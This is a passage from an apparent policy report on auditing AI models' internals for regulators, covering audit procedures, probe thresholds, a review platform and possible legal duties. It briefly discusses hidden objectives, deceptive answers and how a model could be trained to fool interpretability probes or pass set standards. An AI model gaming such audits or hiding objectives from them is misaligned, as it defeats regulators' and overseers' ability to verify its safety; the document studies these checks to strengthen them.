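Even with full access, examiners need an agreed procedure, or each will follow a different one. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* argues that an audit of a model's internals must meet eight requirements, from defining the problem to checking the repair. Experts in the field where the model is used, such as lending or medicine, define what counts as safe. Technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits, then explain them in terms the experts understand and estimate how much the explanation covers. If someone corrects the model, the auditors check whether the correction lasts and what else it changed.

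According to *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, current methods fail two of the eight. They cannot locate circuits automatically in large models, and they cannot translate findings faithfully into an expert's concepts while measuring what the translation leaves out. Both failures would affect the loan model. A loan officer cannot use a finding about three features in a middle layer until someone translates it, and even a good translation could omit half of what led to the refusal.

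Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, divides a similar process into eight research questions. Applied to the bank's language model, they look like this:

| Research question | What it would mean for a refused loan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis generation | List possible causes, such as debt or an earlier refusal on file |
| Localisation | Find the components that made this refusal depend on one of them |
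| Hypothesis testing | Try applications on which the rival explanations predict different results |
| Explanation | Describe the cause in a loan officer's terms |
| Intervention | Reduce an influence that should not be there |
| Verification | Check that the change works on other applications |
| Hallucination detection | Keep monitoring for invented information |
| Robustness | Check that the results hold in the long term |

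Barez uses a medical example to show why testing has to come before explanation. A component that is active for a 72-year-old patient might detect age, but it might also detect risk factors in general, or any number above 50. An examiner can find out by testing the model on a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few. If the examiner mistakes the component for an age detector and someone removes it to prevent age bias, the model may lose its ability to assess risk.

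Barez also proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps experts catch the model's mistakes without making them reject correct answers. This is a better test for an audit than asking whether experts find the explanation satisfying. But he is setting out a research agenda rather than describing a working system, and he wants the same system to find faults and permanently correct them. Regulators who adopt this approach should separate the two jobs, because an examiner who has repaired a model has a reason to certify that the repair worked.

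Seth and Sankarapu's proposal is more specific. They describe a voluntary pilot with six parts:

1. The provider makes a precise claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.
2. It supports the claim with a probe, a patching experiment, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.
3. An independent body sets minimum results in advance, and the provider and the examiner may agree on stricter ones but not on lower ones.
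4. The examiner repeats all three analyses in a secure enclave.
5. Both sides fix the amount of computing in advance, for example one day on a single advanced AI chip.
6. The examiner publishes the result even if the analyses could not be reproduced.

Publishing failures and not letting the provider set the minimum would prevent some selective reporting, where a provider files only its best analysis. Using three kinds of evidence is also sensible, as long as they don't miss the same faults. Suppose two detectors each catch 40% of faults and raise false alarms on 5% of sound models. If their errors are independent, a second clean result reduces the chance of a fault from 6.6% to about 4.2%. If they miss the same faults, the second result adds almost no information.

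The proposed minimum for the probe is an AUC of 0.95, which is less strict than it sounds. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUC catches only half the cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A standard should therefore specify the share of cases the probe must catch at a stated false-alarm rate. Seth and Sankarapu also base their minimum on the study of deceptive answers, and the same threshold is not obviously right for a claim about refusals.

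Their example claim, that a model refuses certain requests, is also easier to check than the absence of hidden objectives, which they say governance most needs to verify. The pilot would still be worth running because it would show whether two laboratories can reproduce the same evidence. Seth and Sankarapu say that if the pilot fails, the law should ask developers to prove less instead of accepting a weaker kind of proof.

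### Keeping the standards up to date

Any fixed procedure may soon be out of date, because researchers keep finding flaws in methods they had trusted. Lan and colleagues therefore propose a three-part plan for continuous review, in which scrutiny continues after a study is published.

The proposed online platform would collect the criticisms, failed replications and partial results that researchers now scatter across forums, chat servers and social media. Users would propose guidelines there and debate them with evidence. If someone suggested a test for circuits and another researcher found a flaw in it, the test and the flaw would appear on the same page, where a professional auditor could see them.

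Guidelines that survive this debate could become standards for audits. Lan and colleagues cite precedents in other fields, such as the GRADE framework for rating the quality of medical evidence. They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and warn against treating them as a checklist, because a study can meet every item and still be wrong.

The third component is software that records which assumptions and experiments a claim depends on. If one of them turns out to be false, the software marks down the claim and alerts the people who follow it. Suppose an authority has accepted 20 filings that rely on the same patching method, and a later study finds that the method fails on long texts. The authority would know at once which filings to reopen, whereas now someone would have to notice the study and remember who had used the method.

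Lan and colleagues presented the proposal at a leading conference on language technology in July 2026, but they acknowledge that the platform has no active users yet. They also leave open who would govern the guidelines and how anyone would enforce them. This matters because employees of AI companies know a lot about these methods and would probably write many of the comments. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, so the platform would let them build a public record of their reviews. An authority that needs such reviews could pay for some of them.

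### Four duties that the law could impose

Lawmakers have several ways to encourage or require evidence from inside models. The table compares four.

| Duty | Main benefit | Main cost | Risk of empty compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose which internal methods the developer used | Outsiders can compare developers and spot missing checks | Low for the developer | High if general statements are enough |
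| Give examiners access | Someone other than the developer can test its claims | Security, and scarce experts | Lower, if the authority uses the access |
| Meet a set standard of evidence | Results become comparable | Developers may be stuck with outdated methods | High, since they can train models to pass |
| Keep unexplained models out of certain uses | People affected can check decisions | Loss of more accurate models in some cases | High unless the law defines "explained" |

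In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that it was too early to require companies to use interpretability, because it was unclear what a law should require. He thought the law should instead require them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that companies could learn from one another and the public could see which ones were acting responsibly. Anthropic already publishes much of this, so the requirement would burden it less than its competitors. The proposal is still reasonable, because even a developer with no such practices could comply by saying so.

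A badly written duty would produce sentences such as "We examined the model's features and found no cause for concern." Bogen warns that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores the real risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a test that lawmakers could adopt. Its survey of existing rules counts a duty to audit as a rule on evaluation only if the duty identifies what the audit examines.

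In a useful disclosure, the developer would state what it was looking for, which version of the model it examined, and how many analyses it tried, including those it abandoned. It would also report the share of planted faults that its method caught and what result would have delayed the release. The law should protect developers that disclose an honest failure, at least if they act on it, because otherwise the safest policy for a company would be not to look for problems.

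Access does more than disclosure to prevent empty compliance, because examiners can ask questions that the developer has not prepared for. The Commission already has this power over general-purpose models. But national authorities supervise the bank's loan system, and the model inside it belongs to another company, whose weights the Commission can inspect. The law could let a national authority ask the Commission's experts to test, for example, whether a record of an earlier refusal affects the model's recommendations. This would be cheaper than giving every authority its own laboratory, and fewer people would have access to the weights. Access helps little if nobody uses it, so the authority should publish how many examinations it has carried out and what kind of access it had.

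It would be premature for the law to set a fixed, general standard of evidence. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks standard benchmarks for the quality of explanations, and they warn of "explanation theater", convincing explanations that fail under scrutiny. A standard could encourage this by giving providers a reason to optimize for whatever it measures. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a provider could train a model to have a representation that a probe detects easily but that plays no part in keeping the model safe. The law could instead start with narrow claims that examiners can check independently, and could require the provider to report the method's detection rate without setting a minimum. Once several teams had reproduced such results, regulators could use them to set one.

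The strictest option would be to bar unexplained models from certain uses. Applying this rule to every language model would amount to a ban, since nobody can fully explain a large one. If the law accepted partial explanations, companies would look for the easiest one to produce. Rudin's narrower rule excludes an opaque model only where a readable one performs as well. This avoids both problems because it depends on a comparison of accuracy that an authority can repeat. The rule suits credit scoring, where readable models already exist, but the law would still have to specify the data for the comparison, such as the lender's own records of who repaid.
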